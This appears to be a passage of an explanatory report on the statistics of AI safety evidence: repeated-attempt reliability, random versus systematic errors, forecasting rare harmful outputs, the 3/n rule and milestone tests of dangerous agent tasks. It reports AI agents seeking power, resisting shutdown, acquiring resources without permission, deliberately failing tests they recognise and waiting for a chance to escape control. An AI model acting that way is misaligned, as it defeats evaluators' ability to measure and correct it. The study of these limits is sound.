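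The cost of training is the main obstacle to better evidence. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) relies on a single model for most of its results, because testing a model again costs much less than training another. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) tested 104 combinations of models and training data with one seed each, so its error bars leave out variation between runs. A bad result that occurs in one run in ten has a 73 percent chance of not appearing in three runs. A developer would need 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it, and is unlikely to repeat its largest training run that often.

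### Succeeding every time

The share of tasks on which a finished agent succeeds in all k attempts is a stricter measure than its average success rate. If the agent's chance of success on a task is p, its chance of succeeding k times in a row is p^k, and the measure is the average of p^k over all the tasks.

The table compares three agents that each succeed in 90 percent of single attempts. The erratic agent has a 90 percent chance of passing each task. The mixed agent always passes half the tasks and passes the others 80 percent of the time. The predictable agent always passes 90 percent of the tasks and always fails the rest.

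| Attempts at each task | Erratic agent | Mixed agent | Predictable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 82% | 90% |
| 4 | 66% | 70% | 90% |
| 8 | 43% | 58% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 51% | 90% |

These figures are for repeated attempts at the same tasks. If a user instead gives each agent eight different tasks, chosen at random from a large pool, all three have a 43 percent chance of completing all eight. The predictable agent is safer only if someone can tell in advance which tasks it will fail and give those to somebody else.

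Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. Each model attempted each task five times. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another attempt, so the share of tasks they passed at least once was well above the share they passed every time. Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on the general tasks, while accuracy rose much more.

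Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. Most agents coped well when Rabanser and colleagues made their tools fail, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded. The newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely. On the general tasks, however, their confidence was not noticeably better at distinguishing attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. Users need that distinction to keep an agent away from tasks it would fail.

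The study covers only two benchmarks, and the customer service one has just 26 tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Five attempts are also too few to distinguish a reliable agent from a fairly reliable one. An agent with a 90 percent chance of passing a task on each attempt has a 59 percent chance of passing it all five times.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time might look excellent on average even if it causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent. In the customer service tests, the newest models broke fewer rules, and most violations were mild or moderate, but a few were severe.

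### Random errors and repeated errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. Some researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

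If a program has probability p of passing a test scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, its average squared error is 1 − p. This is the sum of bias squared, (1 − p)², and variance, p(1 − p). The erratic agent has a 0.9 chance of passing each task, so its error of 0.10 consists of 0.01 from bias and 0.09, or 90 percent, from variance. The predictable agent also has an average error of 0.10, but none of it comes from variance.

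Hägele and colleagues tested several 2025 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from inconsistency. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But among one model's answers to the same question, the longer ones were still more inconsistent, with little difference in accuracy.

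On easy questions, larger models made fewer errors, and a smaller share of those errors were inconsistent. On the hardest questions, the inconsistent share tended to stay the same or grow with model size, though the trend was noisy. This share can grow even when behaviour becomes less erratic. If a program's chance of passing a test rises from 50 to 90 percent, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09, but the inconsistent share rises from 50 to 90 percent because bias falls even faster.

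Inconsistent errors are easier to correct, because averaging several answers removes much of the variance. In one experiment, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If the erratic agent could average ten attempts, its error would fall from 0.10 to about 0.02. But averaging can't correct an action the agent has already taken, such as deleting a database or sending money. Hägele and colleagues point out that many real actions are irreversible, so random errors can build up over a long task.

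They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks had clear right answers, and they don't think the models' training goals conflicted much with those answers. They worry that if developers train a capable model on the wrong goal, that mistake will eventually cause most of its errors. The share of errors that are inconsistent also doesn't measure how much harm each error does. If 99 percent of a system's errors were random slips and 1 percent were attempts to escape human control, most people would worry more about the escape attempts.

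In a series of gambles where any failure is final, a random error can cause failure in any round, but a systematic error can do so only in rounds that contain its trigger. A long record without failures is better evidence against random errors than against systematic ones, because every round tests for random errors, while a systematic error can go unnoticed for any number of rounds if its trigger never occurs.

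### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer might test a model on a thousand requests before release and then serve billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures at that larger scale from tests in which no failure occurred.

Their method uses the fact that a request the model normally refuses may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. By sampling many answers, or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs, they estimated this chance for each request. They then looked at how the highest chance in a batch grows with the size of the batch. If Q is the highest chance that one would expect among n requests, their method assumes that for large n

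−log Q = c × n^(−b),

where c and b are constants. They estimated both from the ten riskiest requests in the test.

For example, suppose the riskiest request has a 0.01 percent chance of a harmful answer in a batch of 100 and a 0.1 percent chance in a batch of 1,000. These chances are 10^(−4) and 10^(−3), so the size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. The method predicts it will shrink by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in batch size.

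| Requests | Highest chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10^(−4), or 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10^(−3), or 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 10^(−2.25), or about 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 10^(−1.69), or about 2% |

Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even if no single request is very risky.

Jones and colleagues tested the method by using 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the risk of the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

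The forecasts' average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the remaining 28 percent must have been off by a typical factor of more than 3,000. Many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points. Even an error of a factor of ten would matter to a regulator that caps risk at 1 percent, because true risks of 0.3 and 3 percent fall on opposite sides of the cap.

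The method also worked fairly well for misaligned actions. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants and used multiple-choice questions to ask whether the assistant would seek power or resist shutdown. Forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by an average of five percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points when the test had found no instructions that made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

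They never predicted across more than a thousandfold increase in requests, while going from a thousand requests to a billion is a millionfold increase. They also drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source, whereas real users find new uses for a model and attackers change tactics when an attack fails. The method would probably also miss a model that behaves perfectly until it finds a real opportunity to escape control, because the tests would show no small probabilities of failure to extrapolate from.

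### Three divided by n

Often a developer has only a record of rounds in which nothing went wrong. If the n rounds are independent and carry the same risk p, the usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which (1 − p)^n equals 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. If the true risk were above the limit, a failure-free record of this length would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

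| Rounds without a failure | 95% upper limit on the risk per round |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Thirty safe releases therefore rule out only risks above about 10 percent, and ruling out a risk of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 safe releases. A company whose risk of catastrophe is capped at 1 percent a month would need about 25 years without one to show from its record alone that it had complied. These figures don't depend on anyone's earlier beliefs about the risk. In the example of the safe and dangerous worlds, ten safe releases gave 90 percent confidence that the risk was zero only because the developer had assumed that just two levels of risk were possible.

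Developers can easily misuse the rule by restarting the count after each failure. Suppose the true risk is 10 percent per release and the changes they make after failures don't reduce it. The first 30 releases have only a 4 percent chance of all being safe, but a developer who keeps restarting the count will reach 30 safe releases in a row after 226 releases on average. The rule works only if the developer decides which releases to count before seeing the results.

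When the risk changes from one release to the next, the 3/n limit applies only to the average risk of past releases, so it doesn't cover a more capable successor.

### Forty failed attempts

More detailed tests can sometimes provide more information from a small sample. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources without permission. In these tests, it is reassuring when the agent fails. Evaluators divide the task into milestones, start the agent at each one, and let it try several times. If it always fails, the result is called a "clean sheet".

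The main example has four milestones with ten failed attempts at each. From these forty failures, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts the agent could make after deployment while they remain 97.5 percent confident that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1 percent. The limit is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps all its progress.

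The calculation is short if the agent's chance of success is the same at every milestone.

1. If that chance is p, forty failures in a row have a probability of (1 − p)^40. This falls to 2.5 percent when p is 8.8 percent, so the tests can't exclude a chance of success as high as that.
2. To complete the task without a failure, the agent must succeed four times in a row. At 8.8 percent each, the probability is 0.088^4, or about 0.00006.
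3. If every failure erases all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row somewhere in its series of attempts. With B attempts, such a run can end in B − 3 places, so the chance of completion is at most (B − 3) × 0.00006. This stays below 1 percent up to 169 attempts.
4. If failures erase nothing, any four successes are enough. With ten attempts the chance of at least four successes is 0.8 percent, and with 11 it is 1.2 percent.

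A checkpoint halfway through the task would save progress after the second milestone. By the paper's general formula, the same forty failures would then certify about 20 attempts.

| What a failure erases | Attempts certified |
|---|---|
| All progress | 169 |
| Progress since a halfway checkpoint | About 20 |
| Nothing | 10 |

Each "attempt" in this table is a try at one milestone. If the agent had failed forty times at the whole task, evaluators could have ruled out only a success rate above 8.8 percent per try. Splitting the task gives a stronger result because the agent has to pass every milestone, and success at each one looks unlikely from the tests.

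The number of tests needed to certify more attempts also depends on whether an agent loses its progress when it fails. Certifying ten times as many attempts takes about ten times as many tests if the agent keeps its progress, but fewer than twice as many if it always has to start again. Developers could therefore certify more attempts with the same number of tests by wiping an agent's working environment after each failure. This would be harder with agents that save notes elsewhere or pass messages to one another, as OpenAI's did in the July attack.

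All this assumes that the agent's chance of success in deployment never exceeds its chance in the tests, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and say the tests do not check it. The model also assumes that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route to the goal.

An extreme example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose that something, such as help from a user, makes every attempt succeed in 8.8 percent of deployments, and that every attempt fails in the rest. Separate tests, each starting afresh, would show an 8.8 percent chance of success at every milestone, as in the calculation. But in 8.8 percent of deployments, the agent would complete the whole task in only four attempts. If the attempts were independent, the chance of this would be about 0.006 percent. An agent that recognises tests and fails them on purpose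 would violate the assumption even more.

### Failures outside the record

None of these studies measures the probability of an irrecoverable failure. The researchers counted harmful answers, failed tasks and misbehaviour in simulations, and could correct or discard the model afterwards.

Even with a perfect record of correcting failures, the risk of ruin could still be high. Suppose again that one release in ten fails seriously, and that people have corrected all of the last 100 serious failures. The 3/n rule then puts the uncorrectable share below about 3 percent, so the risk of ruin could be as high as 0.3 percent per release. At that rate, the chance of ruin over 300 releases would be 59 percent. The 3 percent limit assumes that later failures are no harder to correct than earlier ones.

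Records can also leave out dangers that nobody has thought to look for. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that many catastrophic risks from AI are unobserved and unanticipated. When regulators assess a new drug for liver damage, they already know what the harm looks like and mainly need to estimate how often it happens. With advanced AI, they may not be able to list the events whose probabilities they need. Carpenter and colleagues warn against the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience.

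They propose that one group write detailed stories of possible catastrophes, and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism when the government asks them to estimate their losses from an attack that has never happened. Repeating the exercise would gradually uncover dangers that nobody had imagined, and might show that some frightening stories are implausible. The underwriters' probabilities would still be judgments, with no record of past catastrophes to check them against.
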